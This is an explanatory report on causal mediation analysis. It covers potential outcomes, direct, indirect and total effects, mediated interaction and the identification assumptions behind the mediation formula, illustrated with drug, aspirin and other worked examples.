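# Causal mediation analysis: direct, indirect and total effects, and the assumptions needed to identify them

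## What does it mean for an effect to pass through a mediator?

Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for working out how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and how much takes other routes. Epidemiologists, psychologists and economists use it on data about people. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have borrowed it to trace how a network's input affects its output.

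*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug is the treatment, A, which equals 1 for patients who get it and 0 for those who do not. Aspirin intake is the mediator, M, and recovery is the outcome, Y. The drug can affect recovery indirectly, through the aspirin, or directly, through anything else it does in the body. "Direct" only means "not through this mediator", so the direct route may contain any number of unmeasured biological steps.

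Which quantity matters depends on the decision. A health service that wants to know whether the drug helps patients who go on taking aspirin as they do now needs the total effect, which combines all routes. A doctor deciding whether to discourage aspirin during treatment needs the drug's effects with and without aspirin. A manufacturer who could stop the drug from causing headaches needs to know how much of its benefit would remain. Two large effects of opposite sign can also offset each other in the total. In an older example that Pearl repeats, doctors suspected a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which themselves promote thrombosis. The total effect therefore varies with how likely the women in question are to become pregnant, although the pill's direct biological action stays the same.

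### Potential outcomes and consistency

To state such questions exactly, statisticians use potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome they would have without it. The effect of the treatment on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) illustrates the idea with a patient, Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies within five days, but who would have lived without it. If 1 stands for death, Zeus has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, so the transplant killed him. Another patient, Hera, survives her transplant and would have survived without it, so it had no effect on her five-day survival.

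In practice, nobody can know both values for the same person, because each person either gets the treatment or does not. Researchers therefore usually use averages over a population, which can hide effects on individuals. In Zeus's extended family of 20, ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero, even though the transplant would kill six of them and save six others.

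The mediator also has potential values. M(1) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take on the drug, and M(0) is the amount the same patient would take without it. Here too, an observer sees only one of the two.

The consistency condition connects these hypothetical quantities to data. If a person received treatment a, the outcome we observe is Y(a). *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) states the matching condition for the mediator: if A = a, then M = M(a). Consistency fails when one label covers several different treatments. Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus would survive a transplant by one surgeon but die after one by another, so "Zeus's outcome with a transplant" has no definite value. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, mention obesity, defined only as a body mass index above 30, as a classic ill-defined treatment.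 Mediation analysis requires more, because we also ask what would happen if somebody set the mediator. Two aspirin tablets must then have the same effect whether a patient took them because of a headache or on a doctor's orders.

### Structural equations, causal graphs and confounders

Potential outcomes name the quantities of interest without describing the process that generates them. Structural equations supply that process. For the drug example there are three:

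- A = f_A(U_A)
- M = f_M(A, U_M)
- Y = f_Y(A, M, U_Y)

Each equation gives the causes of the variable on its left. The functions can have any shape, and each U stands for all the other influences on that variable, such as a patient's general tendency to take painkillers in the case of U_M. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. Replacing the equation for A with A = 1 gives the mediator M(1) and the outcome Y(1). Replacing the equation for M with M = m as well gives Y(1, m), the outcome with the drug and with aspirin at a chosen level m. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, shows that every system of structural equations yields a full set of potential outcomes in this way, so researchers can translate between the two.

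A causal graph shows only which variables in the equations directly affect which others. Each variable is a node, and each direct influence is an arrow from cause to effect: A → M, M → Y and A → Y. The indirect route is the path A → M → Y, and the direct route is the arrow A → Y.

The graph also helps us see where data can mislead. In this report, a confounder is a common cause of two variables whose relationship we want to measure. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work regardless, so if we simply compare people who enrolled with people who did not, we attribute some of the effect of motivation to the programme. In the drug example, severe illness might both slow recovery and lead patients to take more aspirin, which would make aspirin look harmful even if it did nothing. Pearl complains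 that some authors apply "confounder" to any variable that merely correlates with both of the others.

### Defining, identifying and estimating an effect

Defining, identifying and estimating an effect are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. Defining an effect means specifying which potential outcomes to compare, and requires no data. Identifying it means showing that, under stated assumptions, it equals some function of the distribution of observable data. Estimating it means computing that function from a finite sample, with some margin of error.

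The total effect in a randomised trial shows how definition, identification and estimation fit together. The effect is defined as the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the population. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, the people who get it do not differ systematically from everyone else, so their average Y(1) equals the average Y(1) in the whole population. By consistency, Y(1) among the treated is their observed outcome. The same reasoning holds for Y(0) among the untreated. The total effect is therefore identified as E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], the difference in average outcome between the two arms. We estimate it by subtracting one sample mean from the other. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not fix a failure of identification. If motivated people choose the job-training programme for themselves, the difference between the groups can reflect their motivation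 as well as the programme's effect, even with a million records.

For much of the history of mediation analysis, researchers fitted a statistical model first and then gave causal names to its coefficients. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (2024) attributes most of the confusion that remains in the human sciences to this practice. The practice has respectable origins, though, and it gives the right answer in one class of models.

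### Multiplying coefficients along a path

The geneticist Sewall Wright invented path analysis in 1918. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) reconstructs his study of how much heredity and environment each contributed to the coat patterns of guinea pigs. A correlation between two relatives combines every connection between them. Wright drew a diagram of the causal connections, attached a coefficient to each arrow, multiplied the coefficients along each path and added up the products. He then set these sums equal to the observed correlations and solved for the unknown coefficients. In a randomly mating group, he attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity, 57.5% to irregularities in development and very little to the environment. The calculation required prior causal knowledge, which Wright took from Mendelian genetics. It also assumed that effects were linear and additive and that causes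 did not interact.

Social scientists took up path analysis several decades later, and in 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published the version that became standard in their field. Pearl's 2014 article explains it with an educational programme (A), the homework a student does (M) and the student's exam score (Y). Suppose both relationships are linear:

- M = α₀ + αA + U_M
- Y = β₀ + βA + γM + U_Y

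The number α is the extra homework that the programme produces, γ is the gain in score from each extra hour of homework, and β is the gain from the programme with homework held fixed. A researcher fits the first equation by regressing M on A and the second by regressing Y on A and M, then multiplies α by γ to get the indirect effect.

Substituting the first equation into the second shows why the pieces add up:

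Y = (β₀ + γα₀) + (β + αγ)A + (γU_M + U_Y)

Moving A from 0 to 1 raises the score by the direct coefficient plus the product, β + αγ. If the programme adds two hours of homework, each hour raises the score by three points, and the programme adds four points by other means, the total is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The chapter *Mediation and Moderation* (Judd and colleagues, 2014) calls this sum the fundamental equation of mediation. It also gives a second way to find the indirect effect, by regressing Y on A alone to get the total and then subtracting β. *A Tutorial on Conducting Mediation Analysis with Exposure Mixtures* (2025) notes that the product and the difference are algebraically the same in linear models without interaction.

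That agreement is not evidence that either number is causal. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, points out that the equality holds among the least-squares coefficients for any three variables, even if confounders are present or the arrows in the diagram point the wrong way. We can interpret the coefficients causally only if we make assumptions about the U terms, most importantly that the unmeasured influences on homework are unrelated to the unmeasured influences on scores.

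### Why coefficients cannot define the effects

Even if every assumption about confounding holds, the product works only because the linear model has a special property: the effect of the treatment is the same at every level of the mediator. When it is not, the treatment and the mediator interact. An interaction adds one term to the outcome equation:

Y = β₀ + βA + γM + δAM + U_Y

With the mediator held at m, the treatment now changes the outcome by β + δm. The direct effect therefore depends on m, and equals β only when m = 0.

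Pearl's 2011 paper describes an invented trial of a drug that affects recovery both directly and by stimulating an enzyme that also affects recovery. The enzyme is present in 40% of untreated patients and 75% of treated ones. The recovery rates are as follows:

| Drug | Enzyme | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|
| No | Absent | 20% |
| No | Present | 30% |
| Yes | Absent | 40% |
| Yes | Present | 80% |

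The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points among patients without the enzyme and by 50 among patients with it. The product of the drug's effect on the enzyme and the enzyme's effect on recovery also has two possible values. The drug raises the share of patients with the enzyme by 35 points, and the enzyme raises the recovery rate by 10 points among untreated patients and by 40 among treated ones, so the product is either 3.5 points or 14.

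If a linear regression of recovery on drug and enzyme leaves out their interaction, its direct coefficient depends on the share of patients who receive the drug. With these figures, the coefficient is about 0.41 if a fifth of the patients in the trial receive the drug, about 0.38 if half do and about 0.35 if four fifths do, even though the drug, the enzyme and the patients are the same in each case. The coefficient changes because the regression averages the 20-point and 50-point effects with weights that depend on how many patients the organisers put in each arm. This makes it a poor basis for defining what the drug does.

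The total effect is clear: 70% of treated patients recover against 24% of untreated ones, a gain of 46 percentage points. It equals β + δα₀ + αγ + αδ. The first two terms give the direct effect with the enzyme at its untreated average. The third is the drug's effect on the enzyme multiplied by the enzyme's effect on recovery in untreated patients. The fourth, αδ, arises only because the drug changes the enzyme and the enzyme changes the drug's effect on recovery. It comes to 10.5 points in the trial, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine whether it belongs to the direct or the indirect effect.

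Yes-or-no outcomes cause similar trouble even without an interaction term. Researchers often model them with logistic regression, which passes a linear sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. Pearl gives an example in which all three path coefficients equal 0.5, so the traditional method gives a direct effect of 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.25 and a mediated share of one third. But the actual changes in probability also depend on the intercept, which this method leaves out. If the mediator has almost no random variation and the intercept is 0, the treatment raises the probability of the outcome from 0.50 to 0.68, or to 0.62 with the mediator kept at its untreated level. In the same model with an intercept of −2, the treatment raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.22, or to 0.18 with the mediator kept at its untreated level. The product and difference methods also stop agreeing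 in such models, and researchers have argued at length over which to trust. A curved relationship between treatment and mediator doesn't cause this problem, because the direct and indirect effects still sum to the total as long as the outcome equation is linear and has no interaction.

The direct effect can be defined by experiment, without reference to coefficients. If every patient's aspirin intake is fixed at the same level and the drug is varied, any change in recovery must have come by the direct route, because the aspirin can no longer respond. With an interaction, the direct effect depends on the chosen level, but it is well defined at each level. No similar experiment defines the indirect effect, because isolating it would require blocking the arrow A → Y while leaving A → M → Y open, and there is no variable on A → Y to hold fixed. Subtracting the direct effect from the total does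 not solve this, since with an interaction the remainder also depends on the level at which aspirin was fixed. Pearl himself wrote in 2000 that the idea of an indirect effect lacked operational meaning.

In his 2001 paper, he asked instead how recovery would change if no patient received the drug but each took the amount of aspirin they would have taken on it. Since nobody receives the drug, any change in recovery is due to the change in aspirin use that the drug would have caused. The outcome is a nested counterfactual, Y(0, M(1)), which is the outcome without treatment when the mediator is set to the value it would have had under treatment.

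## How are total, direct and indirect effects defined with counterfactuals?

Y(0, M(1)) is one of four outcomes that each patient in the aspirin example could have. The four differ in whether the patient gets the drug, and in whether their aspirin intake is what it would be with the drug or without it. If we give a patient the drug and leave their aspirin intake alone, they take M(1), so Y(1, M(1)) is Y(1). Likewise, Y(0, M(0)) is Y(0). The fourth, Y(1, M(0)), is the outcome if the patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would without it.

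The total effect is therefore also the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Both the treatment and the mediator change between the two outcomes. A direct effect compares outcomes when only the treatment changes, and an indirect effect compares them when only the mediator changes. Each has several versions, depending on the value at which we hold the other variable.

### Holding the mediator at a chosen value

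The controlled direct effect at m is the average of Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), which is the drug's average effect when every patient's aspirin dose is fixed at m. Pearl calls this the prescriptive reading of a direct effect, because somebody prescribes the aspirin dose regardless of what each patient would otherwise have taken. A trial can measure it by randomising both the drug and the aspirin dose.

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, discuss a trial in which smoking is the treatment, high blood pressure is the mediator and a heart attack is the outcome. Smoking could have a direct effect on heart attacks in a population where everyone has high blood pressure but no direct effect where nobody does, or the reverse. A non-zero direct effect at either level of blood pressure shows that smoking affects heart attacks by some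 route other than blood pressure, but a zero effect at one level does not rule out such a route, because there may be an effect at the other level.

### Leaving each person's mediator at its own value

Pearl's descriptive reading holds each patient's aspirin use at the amount they would take without the drug, so a patient who would take two tablets a day without the drug still takes two when given it. The pure direct effect is the average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

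Robins and Greenland introduced this quantity in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) while trying to separate an exposure's direct effects from those relayed through an intermediate variable. According to Robins and Richardson, Pearl adopted the definition in 2001 and renamed it the "natural direct effect". They also describe a procedure that would reveal Y(1, M(0)) for a single person. In the aspirin example, we would withhold the drug, record how much aspirin the patient took, return the patient to their original state, and then give the drug with the recorded amount of aspirin. The definition is therefore clear even though the procedure is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death.

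There are four natural effects, because either the treatment or the mediator can change, and whichever stays fixed can have its treated or its untreated value:

| Effect | What changes | What stays fixed | Average of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect | Treatment | Mediator at M(0) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) |
| Total direct effect | Treatment | Mediator at M(1) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) |
| Pure indirect effect | Mediator | Treatment at 0 | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) |
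| Total indirect effect | Mediator | Treatment at 1 | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) |

"Pure" means that the fixed variable has its reference value. The total direct effect leaves out any change in the mediator, so it differs from the total effect despite the similar name.

*Statistical Learning in Mediation Analysis* (Benkeser, Díaz and Carone, 2021) applies these definitions to a flu vaccine, with antibody levels as the mediator. The total indirect effect compares the risk of infection in vaccinated people with the risk they would have if vaccinated but with the antibody levels they would have had without the vaccine. The pure direct effect compares that hypothetical risk with the risk under a placebo.

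All of these effects depend on which mediator is chosen. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, give the example of parents who must sign a form about a flu vaccine's risks before their child receives it. A virologist would choose antibodies as the mediator. A social scientist might choose the signing of the form, because parents who learn of the risks may skip the second dose. The effect through antibodies is indirect for the virologist but part of the direct effect for the social scientist.

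### What does "natural indirect effect" refer to?

Different authors use "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. In Pearl's 2001 paper, it is the pure indirect effect, in which nobody receives the treatment. Benkeser and colleagues use it for the total indirect effect, in which everybody receives the treatment, and give the pure version as an alternative definition. Imai and colleagues use the name for both versions, although they prefer "causal mediation effect" and state which treatment stays fixed.

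The term "natural indirect effect" is ambiguous in applied work too. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, a study of whether smoking causes strokes by widening small veins, uses it for the total indirect effect. *Causal mediation analysis*, an overview for practitioners, describes it as the effect that passes through the mediator, which fits both the pure and total versions. "Natural direct effect" usually means the pure direct effect, but Imai and colleagues use that name for both versions too. When two papers report different natural indirect effects, it helps to check which treatment each held fixed, because they may not disagree about the facts.

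### Two ways to split the total effect

Each natural direct effect pairs with one indirect effect to give the total. To obtain the first pairing, we subtract Y(1, M(0)) from the total effect and add it back:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Taking averages gives:

**total effect = total indirect effect + pure direct effect**

Using Y(0, M(1)) instead gives:

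Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] + [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

**total effect = total direct effect + pure indirect effect**

Both equations hold for each individual and therefore for any average. They need no assumption about linearity or confounding, because they only rearrange the definitions.

The two equations correspond to two orders of making the same pair of changes. Starting from an untreated patient, we could give the drug first and then raise their aspirin intake from M(0) to M(1), or raise the aspirin first and then give the drug. The first change has a pure effect, because the other variable is still at its reference value, and the second has a total effect. The patient ends up in the same condition either way, but the contribution of each change can depend on the order.

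Pearl's paper expresses the total effect as the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment. Withdrawing the drug while keeping aspirin at M(1) changes the outcome by Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(1)), which is the total direct effect with its sign reversed. Subtracting it is therefore the same as adding the total direct effect, as in the earlier equation. In a linear model without interaction, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so Pearl's subtraction becomes the familiar sum of direct and indirect effects.

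The labels "pure" and "total" therefore also depend on which condition we call the reference. If we relabel the drug as the reference and its absence as the treatment, the old total direct effect becomes the new pure direct effect with the opposite sign.

### Mediated interaction

The pure direct and pure indirect effects do not generally add up to the total. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that what researchers often take as the indirect effect contains a pure indirect effect and a further part that comes from interaction. This further part is the mediated interaction, so that:

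**total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction**

To find the mediated interaction, we subtract the pure indirect effect from the total indirect effect, which gives the average of:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

Subtracting the pure direct effect from the total direct effect gives the same expression. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* therefore describes the mediated interaction as the change in the treatment's direct effect when the mediator moves from M(0) to M(1).

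If the mediator is either absent (0) or present (1), we can write a person's mediated interaction as a product:

[Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)] × [M(1) − M(0)]

The first bracket is the interaction, which is the difference between the joint effect of treatment and mediator and the sum of their separate effects. The second is the treatment's effect on the mediator. The product is zero if either is zero. For example, if a treatment works better when the mediator is present but does not change the mediator, the two interact but there is no mediated interaction.

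Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he gets the drug, and whom the drug helps only if he takes aspirin. The pure direct effect is zero because he takes no aspirin when untreated, and the drug does nothing for him without it. If aspirin alone does not help him either, the pure indirect effect is also zero. He recovers with the drug and does not recover without it, so his total effect is 1, all of it mediated interaction. His total direct effect and total indirect effect are also both 1. Splitting the total effect into pure direct and total indirect effects therefore attributes his whole recovery to the indirect route, while splitting it into total direct and pure indirect effects attributes it to the direct route.

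Such cases can be realistic. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins and then works with them against the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can affect the disease alone.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, suggest that doctors already know the distinction between pure mediation and mediated interaction as the one between irreversible and reversible damage. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer if the reflux continues but heals if it stops. This is a mediated interaction because the inflammation causes cancer only if the reflux is also present. High doses of radiation can permanently damage the ovaries or testes and cause infertility even after the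 exposure has ended, which is pure mediation. Ikram and VanderWeele acknowledge that these are simplifications and that many diseases will involve both. They also mention clownfish, which are all born male. One male in a group turns into a female, so the female comes from the males and also needs one of them to produce offspring.

### A worked example

Suppose that we know the whole model for the drug and aspirin. Without the drug, 20% of patients take aspirin, and with it 70% do. The share of patients who recover depends on both:

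| Drug | Aspirin | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% |

Suppose also that the unmeasured influences on aspirin use are independent of the unmeasured influences on recovery. Patients who would take aspirin without the drug then respond to each combination of drug and aspirin in the same way, on average, as patients who would not. This lets us calculate the mean of each nested counterfactual by weighting the recovery rates for one treatment by the aspirin use that belongs to the other:

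- E[Y(0, M(0))] = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14
- E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32
- E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24
- E[Y(1, M(1))] = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

The total effect is 0.62 − 0.14 = 0.48, so the drug raises the recovery rate by 48 percentage points. The pure direct effect is 0.32 − 0.14 = 0.18, and the pure indirect effect is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10. These sum to 0.28, and the remaining 0.20 of the total effect is the mediated interaction. Adding the interaction to the pure indirect effect gives a total indirect effect of 0.30, and adding it to the pure direct effect gives a total direct effect of 0.38.

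The controlled direct effect is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 if nobody takes aspirin and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 if everybody does. Pearl shows that in a simple model like this one, the pure direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is without the treatment, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. For the total direct effect, the weights are the shares of patients who do and don't take aspirin when given the drug, which gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38.

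Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect leaves 0.38 with aspirin absent and −0.02 with aspirin present. This remainder can include more than mediation. If the drug did not change aspirin use, and 20% of patients took aspirin whether or not they received the drug, its total effect would be 0.18 and its controlled direct effect without aspirin would be 0.10. The difference of 0.08 is not an indirect effect, because the drug does not change aspirin use. It arises because 20% of patients take aspirin anyway and the drug helps them more. Ikram and VanderWeele call this part the reference interaction. They divide the total effect into four parts: the controlled direct effect without the mediator, the reference interaction, the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect.

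### The same effects in a linear model

The linear model with an interaction term, M = α₀ + αA + U_M and Y = β₀ + βA + γM + δAM + U_Y, gives every one of these effects as a formula. If U_M and U_Y have an average of zero, setting the treatment to a and the mediator to M(a') gives:

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = β₀ + βa + (γ + δa)(α₀ + αa')

We can find each effect by substituting 0 or 1 for a and a' and subtracting. In the aspirin example, α₀ = 0.2, α = 0.5, β₀ = 0.1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.4.

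| Effect | Formula | Aspirin example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | β + δα₀ + αγ + αδ | 0.48 |
| Controlled direct effect at m | β + δm | 0.10 or 0.50 |
| Pure direct effect | β + δα₀ | 0.18 |
| Total direct effect | β + δ(α₀ + α) | 0.38 |
| Pure indirect effect | αγ | 0.10 |
| Total indirect effect | α(γ + δ) | 0.30 |
| Mediated interaction | αδ | 0.20 |

The product of coefficients, αγ, is therefore the pure indirect effect in this model. The term αδ, which did not clearly belong to either the direct or the indirect effect in Pearl's enzyme trial, is the mediated interaction. If δ is zero, the mediated interaction is zero and the pure and total versions of each effect are equal. Benkeser and colleagues point out that the product of coefficients then gives both versions of the indirect effect.

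These formulas also rely on the coefficients being the same for everyone. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) lists the conditions under which the product of coefficients matches a causal indirect effect. One is that either the treatment's effect on the mediator or the mediator's effect on the outcome is the same for all individuals, or the two effects are independent of each other. Suppose an educational programme persuades half of the students to do two more hours of homework, but homework does not improve their scores. The other half would gain three points from each extra hour, but the programme does not persuade them to do any. The programme adds one hour on average, and an hour adds 1.5 points on average, so the product is 1.5 points, although the true indirect effect is zero for every student.

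### Which effect answers which question?

The controlled direct effect is the right quantity for someone who can set the mediator, such as a doctor advising patients on aspirin. In the worked example, the drug adds 50 percentage points to the recovery rate if every patient takes aspirin and only 10 if none does. The pure direct effect of 18 points would not help the doctor, because it describes patients who keep their old aspirin habits.

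If the manufacturer stopped the drug from causing headaches, patients on it would take only as much aspirin as they would without the drug, so their recovery rate would be E[Y(1, M(0))], or 32%. The pure direct effect of 18 points is the benefit that would remain, and the total indirect effect of 30 points is the benefit that would be lost. Pearl stresses that this is not the same as eliminating headaches, because people also get headaches for reasons unrelated to the drug. Those causes, and the other causes of aspirin use, would stay the same.

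Robins and Richardson give a similar example, based on Pearl's argument, in which a company removes the nicotine from cigarettes. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in the cigarette affects blood pressure. People who smoke the new cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but still inhale every other toxin, so their rate of heart attacks would be the average of Y(1, M(0)). They note that the company achieves this by changing the treatment, without setting anyone's blood pressure. The match with Y(1, M(0)) depends on nicotine and the other toxins acting separately. If nicotine also harmed the heart directly, removing it would remove that harm as well as the effect through blood pressure.

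Pure direct effects also arise in employment law. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), an American appeals court said the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex or other protected group and everything else had been the same. Pearl expresses this as a pure direct effect, with sex as the treatment, qualifications as the mediator and hiring as the outcome. If men are the reference group, the pure direct effect is how much men's hiring would change if employers treated their applications as though they came from women, while the men kept their own qualifications. The pure indirect effect is how much men's hiring would change if they had the qualifications they would have had as women, while employers still treated them as men. If women are the reference group, the direct effect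 holds qualifications at women's levels instead, and the measured discrimination could be different if employers' bias depends on how qualified an applicant is.

Pearl also uses the indirect effect to predict what would happen under a rule that kept employers from learning an applicant's sex. If they could not infer it from anything else, any remaining difference in hiring between men and women would have to come through qualifications. Similarly, a firm that hides a decision from a competitor wants to know the decision's effect without the competitor's reaction, which is a pure direct effect. If the firm instead bluffs the competitor into believing it has made the decision, it wants to know the effect of the reaction alone, which is a pure indirect effect.

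Some researchers want to explain a total effect without having a particular policy in mind. Nguyen and colleagues separate this purpose from questions about hypothetical interventions, and they recommend choosing an effect to fit the research question before choosing a statistical model. Their example is a programme that prepares school students for college and may work partly by increasing self-awareness. Comparing the programme with an altered version that has no influence on self-awareness gives the total indirect effect, which is how much benefit would disappear without the change in self-awareness. Comparing no programme with a version that works only through self-awareness gives the pure indirect effect, which is how much benefit that change would produce by itself.

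### Why the "proportion mediated" has no single value

Researchers often summarise a mediation analysis by the proportion mediated, which is an indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the aspirin example, this is 0.30 / 0.48, or about 63%, using the total indirect effect, and 0.10 / 0.48, or about 21%, using the pure indirect effect. The figures differ because the total indirect effect includes the mediated interaction, which is 42% of the total effect, while the pure indirect effect leaves it in the direct effect. Both figures are correct, and more data would not bring them closer together. For Pearl's patient, the proportion mediated is either 100% or 0%, depending on which indirect effect is used.

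A single percentage is even less informative when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose the birth-control pill directly causes five extra cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women and prevents four by preventing pregnancies, with no interaction. The total effect is one extra case per 10,000, so the proportion mediated is −400%. The two effects, five extra cases and four fewer, are much easier to interpret. In the aspirin example, reporting the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction separately would let readers calculate either proportion.

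## What must be assumed to estimate natural effects from data?

We could calculate the average of Y(1, M(0)) in the worked example because we assumed we knew the whole model. In a real trial, we have only the patients' records, which give Y(1, M(1)) for those who got the drug and Y(0, M(0)) for those who did not. No patient's record contains Y(1, M(0)).

Randomising the drug does not fill this gap. To give treated patients the aspirin they would have taken without the drug, the organisers would first have to observe them untreated. Pearl explained in 2001 that an experiment with two separate groups cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug. According to Pearl's 2014 article, researchers neglected natural effects for nine years after Robins and Greenland noted this limitation in 1992, because they thought the effects had no empirical content.

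We can use other people's outcomes to estimate the one we can't observe. For an untreated patient, we observe M(0), the amount of aspirin they take without the drug. If we find treated patients who resemble this patient and took the same amount of aspirin, we may be able to use their recovery rate to estimate how the patient would have fared on the drug with M(0). Whether this works depends on why some people get the drug and why some take aspirin.

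### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues stated one of the most widely used sets of conditions in 2010, under the name sequential ignorability. It consists of two independence conditions and a positivity condition, which must hold for a and a' equal to 0 or 1 and for all values m and c:

- Treatment ignorability: {Y(a', m), M(a)} ⊥⊥ A | C = c
- Mediator ignorability: Y(a', m) ⊥⊥ M(a) | A = a, C = c
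- Positivity: P(A = a | C = c) > 0 and P(M(a) = m | A = a, C = c) > 0

The symbol ⊥⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with".

Treatment ignorability means that, among people with the same covariates C, those who get the drug do not differ systematically from those who don't, either in the aspirin they would take or in how they would recover. Assigning the drug by coin flip guarantees this. If doctors choose who gets the drug, C must account for whatever influences their choice and is also related to aspirin use or recovery.

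Mediator ignorability means that, among people with the same treatment and covariates, those who take aspirin do not differ systematically from those who don't in how they would recover under any combination of drug and aspirin. If severe illness makes patients take more aspirin and slows their recovery, the condition fails unless C includes severity. Because a' need not equal a, the condition also covers outcomes under the treatment a patient did not receive, so among untreated patients with the same covariates, aspirin intake must be unrelated to how they would have recovered with the drug.

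Positivity ensures that the data include comparable people whose outcomes can be used to estimate the unobserved ones. If every migraine sufferer on the drug takes aspirin, there are no data on how migraine sufferers fare on the drug without aspirin.

In earlier work, sequential ignorability allowed researchers to adjust for confounders that arise after treatment, but the version used by Imai and colleagues allows only covariates that the treatment does not affect. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, adopt the newer version but note that Robins and Richardson object to using the same name for it because of this difference.

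### Deriving the mediation formula

We want to express the average of Y(1, M(0)) among people with covariates c using only quantities that appear in the data. For simplicity, assume that the mediator is discrete, such as a number of tablets. The derivation has five lines, each equal to the one before.

1. Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, C = c] × P(M(0) = m | C = c)

We group people by their value of M(0) and average over the groups. For anyone whose M(0) equals m, Y(1, M(0)) is Y(1, m) by definition, so this line needs no assumption about confounding.

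2. Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | C = c] × P(M(0) = m | C = c)

Cross-world independence, Y(1, m) ⊥⊥ M(0) | C = c, lets us drop M(0) from the first factor. It requires that, among people with the same C, those who would take two tablets without the drug would have the same average outcome as those who would take none, if both groups were given the drug and the same number of tablets.

3. Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | A = 1, C = c] × P(M(0) = m | A = 0, C = c)

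   Treatment ignorability lets us measure the first factor in the treated group and the second in the untreated group.

4. Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | A = 1, M = m, C = c] × P(M(0) = m | A = 0, C = c)

   By mediator ignorability, treated people who took dose m are representative of all treated people with the same covariates.

5. Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m, C = c] × P(M = m | A = 0, C = c)

   Consistency replaces the remaining potential values with recorded ones. Treated people who took dose m show Y(1, m), and untreated people show M(0).

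Averaging over the covariates gives the mediation formula:

**E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ꜀ Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m, C = c] × P(M = m | A = 0, C = c) × P(C = c)**

Positivity guarantees that each of these averages exists. For a continuous mediator, integrals replace the sums. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser note that the formula closely resembles the one for the ordinary treated average, E[Y(1)]. The only difference is that the mediator's distribution comes from the untreated group instead of the treated group.

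Line 2 uses cross-world independence, which is not on the list of conditions in sequential ignorability. Imai and colleagues' proof derives it by a detour through the untreated group:

E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, C = c]
= E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, A = 0, C = c]
= E[Y(1, m) | A = 0, C = c]
= E[Y(1, m) | C = c]

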